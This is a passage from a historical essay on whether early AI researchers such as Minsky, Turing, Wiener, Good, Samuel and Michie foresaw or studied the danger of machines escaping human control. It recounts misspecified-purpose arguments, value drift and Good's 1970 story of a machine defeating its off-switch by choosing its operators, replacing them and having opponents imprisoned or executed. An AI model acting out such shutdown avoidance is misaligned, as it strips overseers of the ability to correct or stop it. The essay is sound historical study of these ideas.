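Minsky set out to review the whole field in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He noted that nobody had yet published a general discussion of its outstanding problems, so his survey is the period's closest thing to an official agenda. He divided the work into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

Minsky also mentioned the danger on the first page. He imagined a visitor to Earth who hears that computers "must be restrained, lest they overwhelm us by might, persuasion" or terrible truths, but also hears people complain that computers are slavish and dull. If the visitor looked for himself, he would find only a few programs that proved minor theorems, played games or told printed letters apart. Minsky asked whether this was enough to justify "deep concern". He believed it was, and that people were on the threshold of an era "strongly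 influenced, and quite possibly dominated, by intelligent problem-solving machines". But he said that his purpose was not to guess about the future, and went on to the problem of search.

This is a rather faint remark, since Minsky was reporting other people's warning and making fun of its tone. Still, it is unusually good evidence that he already knew of the idea when he left control off the list. He thought some concern was reasonable but left the subject out of the paper's scope.

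The survey contains a more technical passage that bears on goals. Minsky described learning by reinforcement, in which a "Trainer" rewards behaviour he likes and the machine becomes more likely to repeat it. If p is the machine's probability of turning right, each reward for turning right changes it to

new p = q × p + (1 − q)

where q is a number between 0 and 1. With q at 0.9, one reward raises p from 0.5 to 0.55, and a second raises it to 0.595. The Trainer need not know how to solve the problem himself, provided he can recognise success or improvement. The machine's goal is therefore whatever the Trainer rewards.

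A Trainer who can recognise only a finished solution gives little help on a long problem. Minsky therefore suggested adding a unit that learns which events usually come before a reward and produces reward signals when they occur. These signals could guide the machine through the intermediate steps. Eventually, he wrote, the machine should be able to "detach itself from the Trainer, and become autonomous".

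He saw two problems with this. First, the unit's own signals could feed back into it and reinforce themselves, a loop that would be extremely difficult to stabilise. Second, with so much autonomy, "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

This passage may be the first technical statement of the problem that a trained machine may come to pursue something its trainer never intended. Minsky might well have accepted that description, since it is close to what he wrote. The passage doesn't count as a mention of safety, however, because by "non-adaptive" he seems to have meant that the machine would stop getting better at its problems. He did not say that it might hurt anyone, and he proposed no remedy for drifting values. Still, the passage shows that the ideas needed to pose a research problem were in print in 1961, in a section that anyone working on learning machines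 had reason to read.

Near the end, Minsky answered Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose program played draughts. Samuel had argued in a reply to Wiener that computers do only what they are instructed to do. Minsky agreed that computers follow instructions but denied that the programmer must therefore know what will happen. He argued that a programmer could set up an evolving system whose limits were unclear or even incomprehensible to him. Good (1962) made a similar point the following year, when he wrote that the old saying about computers doing only what they are programmed to do had begun to wear thin.

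People who fear losing control of machines rely on the premise that a machine can do something its programmer did not anticipate. Minsky used this premise to argue that the programmer of such a machine can't take all the credit for its intelligence. Minsky also mentioned that the programmer would not be fully responsible for what the machine did, but he did not ask who would be.

### The textbook of 1963 and the paper of 1969

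*Computers and Thought*, which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited in 1963, collected the field's best-known papers for students. It reprinted Minsky's survey, so his remark about restraining machines and his sentence about drifting values reached the next generation of researchers. Most of the other papers described particular programs, which played draughts and chess or proved theorems in geometry and logic. The programmers had built in each program's goal, which was to win or to find a proof. The editors left out the social implications of AI, although Good's 1962 essay was on that subject, and the collection adds nothing on safety more substantial than a remark.

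In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, which shaped work on machine reasoning for many years. They wanted a program that, like the advice taker, would be given its goal from outside and would decide what to do by inferring that a certain strategy would achieve it.

McCarthy and Hayes also named the frame problem, which is how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every such fact. Someone who tells a program that driving moves the car must also tell it that driving doesn't change the car's colour. This is close to a safety question, because a machine that can't predict the side effects of its actions can't avoid the bad ones. But the frame problem concerns only prediction. Solving it would let a program predict that its route went through the flower beds, but wouldn't make it go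 round them. Powell (2023) points out in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that the 1969 paper doesn't refer to social implications either.

### How much the silence means

These omissions are more surprising if the founders expected to succeed soon. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed several histories of AI and traced many of the famous forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that people commonly exaggerate the best-known forecasts from those years.

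Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser dates the prediction to 1960 and quotes the passage around it. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual jobs, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, meaning that in this work they would be furthest ahead of machines or least behind them. He was describing an economy in which people still had jobs, so it isn't clear that he meant machines equal to people in every respect. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed another famous forecast to Minsky, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found so many errors in the article that he distrusted it.

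Other forecasts are better documented. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

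Some researchers were more cautious. McCarthy warned his Teddington audience that people might not realise how far away human-like learning was. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser knew of is from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The survey falls just outside the period, and some enthusiasm may already have worn off.

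Optimism was therefore common but not universal. Minsky is the hardest to excuse for not discussing how to control such machines, because he expected them within his lifetime and had just agreed that concern was justified.

The Dartmouth proposal was a short request for money, and the Rockefeller Foundation official who received the idea doubted that funds would be available for so visionary a project. Its four applicants therefore had good reason to leave out a paragraph on how their success might turn out badly. McCarthy's paper on the advice taker was about one unwritten program and had no natural place for such a discussion. Both documents are nearly worthless as evidence of whether these men had ever thought about dangerous machines.

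These documents are much better evidence about the research agenda. The Dartmouth proposers listed problems for ten scientists to work on over a summer, and included one as speculative as the role of randomness in creativity. If they had thought of control as a research problem, they could have added it as an eighth topic in three sentences, the same length they gave self-improvement. Minsky had far more space and was trying to map the whole field. He raised the danger but left it out of his five areas, which is stronger evidence for the weak claim than if he had never mentioned it.

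The documents also suggest why control did not look like a research problem. In all of them a person supplies the goal, whether as a test for a valid answer, a premise in a formal language, a reward from a Trainer or the rules of a game. The hard part was getting a machine to achieve any goal at all. McCarthy's paper gives some support to the LessWrong guess that people pictured instructing a machine as they would a human assistant. He wanted a system that a person could instruct with no more knowledge of its workings than he would need "to instruct a human". He described human instruction as a few statements of what is wanted and facts about the situation. He did not discuss what might happen if the machine took those statements more literally than a human would.

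### Jobs, society and the machine's own goals

Minsky and Simon also contributed to *Computers and the World of the Future*, a 1964 volume that Powell describes as exploring the impact of computing on society. She cites it to show that AI researchers had considered the subject before they met to discuss it in 1972.

But the impact of computing on society is mostly a matter of what people do with computers and how that affects other people. Simon's 1960 forecast was also about this kind of impact. He worked out which occupations people would still have once machines were very capable, and he took for granted that the machines would do the work their owners gave them.

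People had good reasons to worry about jobs. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Factory workers in 1964 could see automation arriving, but nobody had seen a machine with goals of its own.

In October 1964, *Fortune* published Gilbert Burck's article "Will the computer outwit man?". According to *Fortune*'s 2024 account of it, Burck found fears of mass unemployment, and even of the end of civilisation, around the scientists doing the work. He also reported that AI researchers foresaw "an era dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". This is so close to Minsky's 1961 sentence, which said "quite possibly dominated", that Burck probably took it from there. If so, he dropped Minsky's qualification and attributed one man's prediction to AI researchers in general. Press reports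 are therefore poor evidence of how many scientists held such fears.

Burck himself warned about people handing decisions over to machines. He told businesses that a company that left its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors, and he feared that computers would also tempt people to give up moral and social decisions. This is partly a worry about losing control, but here people give up control voluntarily, because the machine is convenient, and they could presumably take it back.

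*Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature built around an interview with Wiener, also quotes a Dr Fano, who compared the computer to a knife. A knife is a tool for eating that becomes a weapon in irresponsible hands, he argued, but nobody would ban knives for that reason. The comparison covers people misusing a computer, but not the machine in Minsky's survey, which might detach itself from its Trainer, after which its values might drift.

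## Turing, Wiener and Good on machines that escape control

Turing, Wiener and Good each described machines that would act against people's wishes even though nobody was misusing them, unlike Fano's knife, which does nothing until somebody picks it up. Their writing is the best evidence against the strong claim that early researchers never saw the danger. Whether it also counts against the weak claim that nobody worked on the problem depends on what the three proposed to do.

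### Turing's two talks

Turing gave two radio talks about thinking machines around 1951. In one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), broadcast on the BBC programme *The '51 Society*, he asked what would follow if people could build machines that learned to think. He thought such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Turing concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* as a source for the idea.

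Turing made only a remark about machines escaping control, and he proposed nothing to prevent it. He thought intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs would oppose the machines, but he did not ask how people might keep control.

The BBC broadcast Turing's other talk, *Can digital computers think?*, on 15 May 1951. In it he said that even if people could keep control of the machines, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel greatly humbled. He did not recommend this or ask whether it would work. His subject was the humiliation, which he compared to being overtaken by the pig or the rat.

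This passage comes from Turing's discussion of the irrational reasons people have for opposing the idea of a thinking machine, mainly that they do not like it. But he also said that the danger "can give us anxiety", and that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called this danger remote, though he expected thinking machines themselves much sooner. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a person.

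Turing again mentions the danger only in passing, in about 160 of the roughly 2,000 words of *Can Digital Computers Think?*. The only restraint he asked for was that nobody put great effort into giving machines a human shape. His objection was a matter of taste, since he thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace, in the same talk, turned out to matter more. Lovelace had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never finished, could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order, but denied that people must therefore know what they are doing when they give the orders, or what the consequences will be. A gardener need not understand germination for a planted seed to come up. Turing found this encouraging, and said that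 people should be pleased when a machine surprises them, as a teacher is when a pupil does. Nine years later Wiener based a warning on the same observation.

### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in *Science* and was adapted from a lecture Wiener gave in Chicago in December 1959. In it, he argued that a machine's makers could not always step in and change what it was doing. He began with the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, which many people took to mean that they could.

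Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to act, and then their criticism comes too late to prevent the damage. Similarly, a driver whose senses report too slowly hits the wall before he brakes. The argument applies even if the machine is no cleverer than its operators, as long as it is faster.

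His main example was the program that played draughts at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives each possible move a score, such as

score = w₁ × pieces gained + w₂ × command of the board + w₃ × mobility

and plays the move with the highest score. The programmer fixes the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance. A learning program stops from time to time, looks back over its past games, and works out which weights would have fitted the games it won as opposed to those it lost. It then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the man who had written it.

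Wiener concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is too strong, because a program that beats its programmer at draughts is still doing what he wanted, even though he can no longer predict its moves or say why it chose them. Wiener put this better later in the article, where he wrote that automation takes away the designer's effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

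This loss is harmless in draughts, so Wiener turned to the example of nuclear war. He thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its trainers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

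Wiener then explained that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because the operator may learn too late that he should have used it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no report of where his limbs are. For example, the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

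Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after his son is killed by machinery at work. Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

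On Wiener's account, a disaster happens only if the machine's purpose is wrong and people can't correct the machine in time. People can therefore avoid disaster either by keeping machines slow and intelligible enough to correct or by getting the purpose right. Wiener demanded that they get the purpose right wherever correction was impossible. He argued for this requirement unusually well, but he gave no method for either approach. His closing advice to scientists was to use their full imagination in asking where new powers might lead.

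When Dafoe and Russell credited Wiener with this warning in 2016, they described a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Wiener's warning does not require such intelligence, so it applies more widely, even to a bottle factory, which has almost none.

Wiener had a separate argument about intelligence. He wrote that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that machines would come closer to doing the same as they improved. This is much less convincing than his argument from purpose, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before he had a master, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

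About two-fifths of the article describes how people and machines play games, and nearly all the rest is about the danger. No other early text by a well-known scientist is as fully devoted to the subject. The central idea was already more than ten years old. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener wrote an essay for the *New York Times* in 1949 predicting that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". The editor asked for changes that Wiener declined to make, and the newspaper did not print the essay.

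### Samuel's reply

Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the draughts program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his reply. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out that someone has not put in. Any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from those by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

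This reply does not refute Wiener's argument about purpose, because the argument does not depend on machines having a will. The owner of the bottle factory wanted a profit, but he instructed the machine to make as many bottles as possible, and it did. Samuel could describe this in his own terms and the result would be the same.

In writing "as specified in advance", Samuel treated what a programmer intends and what he specifies as the same thing, much as McCarthy had done in designing the advice taker. Wiener's point was that they can differ. The subsidiary intentions are a further problem, because a programmer can write down every rule and still not foresee what follows from them. Turing had said this in 1951, and Minsky and Good both said it again within two years of Samuel's reply.

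Samuel's experience with his draughts program may have made it hard to see the difference between the goal a programmer specifies and what he wants. The rules of draughts define a win completely, so a programmer who specifies a win has specified exactly what he wants. There are no such rules for what a country wants from a war or an owner wants from a factory.

Even if Samuel was right that all of a machine's behaviour comes from people, it does not follow that people can interfere in time, and Wiener had rejected that inference in his opening paragraphs. Samuel did have an answer to the parts of the article about slaves and Butler's prophecy, where Wiener wrote as if machines might have wishes. Wiener invited that answer by mixing the two arguments.

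Twenty years later Samuel had not changed his mind. The mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, and Samuel (1981) compared it favourably with the *Science* article, in which he found "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

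In the same comments, however, Samuel quoted Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from an independent will, and called this conclusion still valid. A badly chosen purpose is one of those shortcomings, so Samuel had accepted most of what Wiener's later argument requires. They still disagreed about how likely the harm was and who deserved the blame. If the blame belongs to programmers, as Samuel believed, then somebody ought to have worked out how programmers could specify purposes safely, but he did not take that step.

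### Good's four papers

Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, returned to the subject over more than twenty years. Writing in 1959 about perceptrons (simple networks that learn to recognise patterns) and other automata, he predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work. The outcome would be either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. In the next sentence, he said that people must give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He proposed this approach, benevolent design rather than external restraint, a year before Wiener's article, but he gave no method for it.

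Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

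The first step follows from the definition, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must surpass them at designing machines. An explosion also requires an assumption about the size of later improvements. If, to use invented numbers, each machine were 10% better than the one before, then after 50 generations the latest would be about 117 times as good as the first. If instead each improvement were half the size of the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines would never be more than about 21% better than the first, however many were built. Good gave no reason in the argument itself to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones, so an explosion is possible on his premises but does not follow from them, and "unquestionably" is too strong.

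Good concluded that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything again, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This leaves the problem of control to the machine. People can rely on its advice only if it is already docile, and Good did not explain how to make it so. He may have hoped, reasonably, that a machine honest enough to answer one question would be easier to build than one that served people in everything, but somebody would still have to build the honest machine.

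The condition also covers only the first machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. If each machine had a 95% chance of being as docile as its designer (again an invented figure), the chance of keeping that docility through 20 generations would be about 36%.

Control was a very small part of Good's 1965 paper. According to its table of contents, the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of its 58 pages. Most of the other pages are about how groups of nerve cells might store meanings and memories, which Good thought people would need to understand to build such a machine. He opened the paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building one early. On its own, his condition that the machine be docile is hardly more than a remark, and it is weaker than his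 1959 statement.

Good wrote more about the danger in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to consider it. Some people had suggested being ready to switch off its power. Good answered with a story in which the machine gets past the switch mostly by giving advice. It recommends who should operate it, selecting older men who are not worried about losing their jobs, and advises that they be well paid. It then replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

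Turing had supposed in passing that people might control machines by turning off the power. Wiener objected that they might not know when to do it. Good added that a clever machine could make sure that nobody in charge of the switch wanted to use it. He did not explain why a machine would try to avoid being switched off, so his story shows only that it might be able to. Burden and colleagues credit Stephen Omohundro, writing after 2005, with the general explanation that a machine must continue to exist to achieve almost any goal.

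In his 1970 paper, Good advised watching the machines' motivation, which he compared to keeping an eye on politicians, and called for an association. He said he raised the matter mainly in the hope that it would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He was thus both stating a requirement and asking for a programme. An association could have produced the methods that Good lacked.

Even so, the danger was only one topic in a 13-page paper. Two of the abstract's six sentences concern the ultraintelligent machine and the association. The others cover the history of computers, their division into thirteen generations (five of which had not yet arrived), a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation, and a long list of future uses.

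Good's attitude was also more mixed than simple alarm. He reasoned that if unconscious machines replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy or suffer anything, and the value of such a world would be zero. He thought this preferable to many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he judged the value of those societies to be negative. A reader who accepted that calculation would have felt less urgency about safeguards than Good's request for an association suggests.

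In 1982 Good wrote about how to design an ethical machine. Philosophers had failed to settle the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and he asked whether designers had to wait for them. One approach he would not rule out was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. Of the texts by Turing, Wiener and Good, this is the only one that proposes a method.

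Good's idea of asking a machine for an ethics has the same problem he had described in 1970. A machine that would recommend operators to suit its own purposes could also recommend an ethics to suit those purposes. People could trust its answer only if they had already made the machine trustworthy, and they wanted the ethics in order to do that. Good proposed the idea very tentatively and may have seen this problem, but he did not offer a solution.

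### Who took up the question

Nobody seems to have founded Good's association, though it would have been practical at the time. According to Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* (2022), the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society of computer scientists, had had a special interest group on computers and society since 1969. In Germany, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had predicted in 1968 that computers would transform people's lives, soon became founding director of a Max Planck Institute for research into life in a scientific-technical world, so state funders were willing to pay for work on the long-term effects of technology. The first institute devoted to the safety of very capable AI was Yudkowsky's, founded thirty years after Good's request.

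Few writers before 2000 can be shown to have used Good's argument, and Burden and colleagues name two. The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence almost word for word in 1974, but added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. He also thought that a merely intelligent man could hardly predict what it would do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's definition and the explosion passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The readings for the 1972 conference on the social implications of machine intelligence also included a paper by Good. None of these people is known to have tried to improve on Good's few remarks about docility or motivation.

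The 1965 paper's later fame can give a false impression of its early influence. Gizmodo has described its central passage as a proof that is rarely left out of discussions of AI, but that description applies to discussions in the twenty-first century, when people who already cared about the subject looked for earlier work on it.

Wiener had a much larger audience than Good from the start. Newspapers compared him to a better-educated Butler, and at least one printed a story in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains were no threat. In 1961 Felicia Lamport published a comic poem about thinking machines so disobedient that scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners". *Man and Machine in the 1960s* reprints the poem.

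The argument changed as it became popular. Wiener had illustrated literal obedience with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom nearly drowns him by carrying water exactly as ordered. Burck's 1964 article in *Fortune* opened with the same story, but set it beside Frankenstein's monster as an example of things that people make and that then overwhelm them. Samuel had a good answer to the fear of a machine that hates its maker, as the monster does, but none to the separate problem of a machine that follows its orders too well, so the popular version was easier for AI researchers to dismiss.

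Wiener's more serious readers were mostly outside AI. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Sungook Hong treats the *Science* article as the beginning of a new view of people and machines, and follows that view through debates about automation, nuclear weapons and what makes people human. Müller presents Wiener as an early voice in what became computer ethics, a field whose concerns in the 1960s were chiefly privacy, data security and the power that information gives. Philosophers and social critics could discuss whether people were becoming servants of their machines, but they were not in a position to work out how to make a program's scoring rule match its owner's wishes.

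Some of the people who later worked on that problem appear not to have learned it from Wiener. A LessWrong user, writing in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how closely passages from the 1960 article matched the forum's own discussions of AI risk, which suggests that the user had not learned the argument from him.

### Cybernetics and AI

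Wiener's field, cybernetics, was a rival of AI, and the split between them may have kept his question out of AI research. The basic unit in cybernetics was the feedback loop, in which a device compares what has happened with its target and corrects itself, like a torpedo following a ship. Wiener regarded human action as feedback too, so he also described the operator who watches a machine and corrects it, including an operator whose information arrives late. In the founding documents of AI, a person supplies a goal and then plays little further part. Researchers trained by Wiener would have found it natural to ask what happens when the operator can't keep up.

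Some AI researchers were certainly hostile to Wiener. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep clear of him, and Samuel scorned him for twenty years. In the late 1960s Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, titled a section of *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". That section comes directly after one on a prediction by Simon, so Papert was probably objecting to Wiener's claims about what machines could do, not to his warnings.

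The technical ideas seem to have suffered from the separation. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) describes recent machine learning as reviving Wiener's work on feedback and stability almost eight decades after he published it. The paper is about how well programs learn from data they helped select, which has little to do with choosing a machine's purpose. But if machine learning researchers could neglect the mathematics of feedback for so long, they may plausibly have neglected Wiener's warning too, since he expressed it in the same terms.

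Still, the rivalry cannot have kept AI researchers ignorant of Wiener's argument, even though they did not make it a research problem. Wiener published it in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals. One of the field's best-known programmers replied there within five months, and Minsky disputed that reply in his survey the following year.

In his account of cybernetics in the 1960s, Hong mentions no research on how to give machines the right purposes. He describes symposiums on self-organising systems, several funded by the American Navy and Air Force, and a second wave of theory that included the observer in the system. One historian's survey could easily have missed a small project, but it would probably have included a flourishing line of research. The rivalry would be a good explanation if cyberneticists had pursued such research while AI researchers ignored them.

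Unlike Wiener, Good did not lead a rival field. He wrote about perceptrons and programs in the terms AI researchers used, and in 1965 he published in *Advances in Computers*, an ordinary series for computer scientists. AI researchers had no quarrel with him that would have made them ignore his warnings. If rivalry had been the main obstacle, they should have taken up Good's warnings more readily than Wiener's, but there is no sign that they did.

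## The 1972 Serbelloni meeting and the dispute over Weizenbaum

In June 1972 Good's old friend Donald Michie organised a meeting that was the nearest thing to the association Good had asked for in 1970. Michie had worked with Good at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and now directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University. Ten men, including Michie, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy and spent five days discussing the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Powell has reconstructed the meeting from Michie's papers and the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it.

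Five of the ten worked at universities: Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green, Alan Robinson and Peter Landin. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". McCarthy had moved to Stanford in 1962 and was writing to Michie from its computer science department in April 1972, though Powell places him at MIT.

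McCarthy's best-known papers up to 1969 do not discuss harm, but the records of this meeting show what he and his colleagues thought when someone asked them about it directly.

### From responsibility to implications

Michie began corresponding with the foundation in August 1970. In April 1971 he meant to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Researcher" and planned to discuss only threats, naming unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellects, and military dangers. By the time the group met, the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad.

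Powell considers the new title significant because responsibility concerns what researchers ought to do, whereas implications are something they can forecast. The new title also covered benefits. Those the group listed included computer aids for artists and composers, and an "overwhelming" contribution to scientific understanding.

Michie chose the reading mostly from his own circle. It included Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, the 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes, Green's technical reply to that paper, and a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT professor who had written ELIZA. Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society relied on computer scientists to protect the public. He wanted people to look at the side effects of computing, including its effect on "man's image of himself".

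The psychologist Richard Gregory, a former colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh who did not attend, wrote the only paper mainly about the meeting's theme as Michie had first conceived it. Gregory pointed out that technologies often do harm in ways nobody is watching for. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led builders to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. He also argued that whether to have a machine judge was a moral question that nobody could settle by adding up outcomes. He proposed making machine intelligence substantially different from human intelligence to avoid the worst effects on society.

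Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, although its subject, machines that people could not understand well enough to control, later worried the group.

### The dangers they listed

Green wrote but did not publish an outline of the discussion, and Powell quotes six dangers from it. Three concern what people might do with the machines: "aids for political megalomaniacs", a democratic tyranny that used computers to watch and persuade its citizens, and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. A fourth is the loss of freedom when people hand their decisions over to machines.

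The other two are closer to AI safety. One is "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", and the other is the disregard of human values by autonomous networks that run cities. Because the second concerns the machine's own goals, it is one of the clearest statements any group of AI researchers had yet made of the need for benevolent design.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) described how this might happen. Cities would first use ordinary computing to link the computers that already handled telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banking and hospitals. Later, engineers would add programs that could plan and make decisions on their own, borrowing them from robots built to explore space and the oceans. People might then depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control. As in Wiener's argument, the system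 would not need to be cleverer than its operators.

The group also discussed remedies. Green listed state control of access to large databases and monitoring at critical points in society as protections against megalomaniacs. To guard against the loss of control, the group wanted research on programs that could understand other programs, and Michie added auditing procedures and programs to teach users how their systems worked. These suggestions only just count as proposals, the third of the four grades of attention, because Michie named the program-understanding program and gave its purpose but did not explain how one might work.

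Michie didn't include any of this in his research goals. Earlier in the same article he listed seven abilities that a complete intelligent system must have, such as recovering from errors and working out its own approach when given a new goal. None of the seven was an ability to make itself understood to the people in charge. He discussed the danger and its remedies on the last page, under the heading "Implications and Forecasting".

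At the end of the meeting, the group signed a joint conclusion and sent it to the foundation. They agreed that computer science and automation were having increasingly important social consequences. But they wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree", and they did not call for any action.

### Sixty-seven opinions on a takeover

Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. It asked when machines would match adult human intelligence and when they would lead to significant industrial products. It also asked whether human culture would be enhanced, unaffected or left to atrophy. The final question was about the risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines.

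Later in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered the questionnaire, and Muehlhauser cites their forecasts of human-level machines. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran this poll himself, but he very likely did, because Powell found that he had used the same questions at Serbelloni.

Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. On the takeover question, Michie reported that about half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

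Michie printed no figures for this question and did not report how many people answered it. If all 67 did, about 33 saw more than a negligible risk, and if only 40 did, about 20 saw one. Respondents may also have meant very different things by "substantial", and the word "ultimate" set no date for the event. The result is still much better evidence of opinion in the field than a list of famous warnings, because Michie asked people whether or not they had shown any interest in the question. It makes the strong claim that nobody saw the danger untenable for 1972. It also supports the weak claim, since at least a large minority of these computer scientists thought the risk was real and hardly any of them worked on it.

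One explanation is that they thought the machines were far away. More than 70% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take longer than 20 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarks that they do not seem especially optimistic for such an early group. Someone can consistently believe that a risk is substantial and that it is decades away. Michie did not report whether the people who worried about a takeover also expected the machines soon, so we can't tell from his results how many respondents reasoned this way.

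A second study appeared in August 1973 at the third international conference on AI, held at Stanford. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) imagined products that AI research might lead to and asked experts about them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The abstract lists questions about when each product would exist as a prototype and on the market, and whether its applications were possible and desirable, but none about control. An expert could still have called a product undesirable because it would be hard to control.

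Although Firschein and colleagues described machines as still far from human thought, they considered it increasingly important to study the machines' effects.

The same conference held three sessions on AI's funding, applications and impact. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) welcomed this as a "timely burst of attention". The phrase suggests that such attention was unusual.

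### "Too early"

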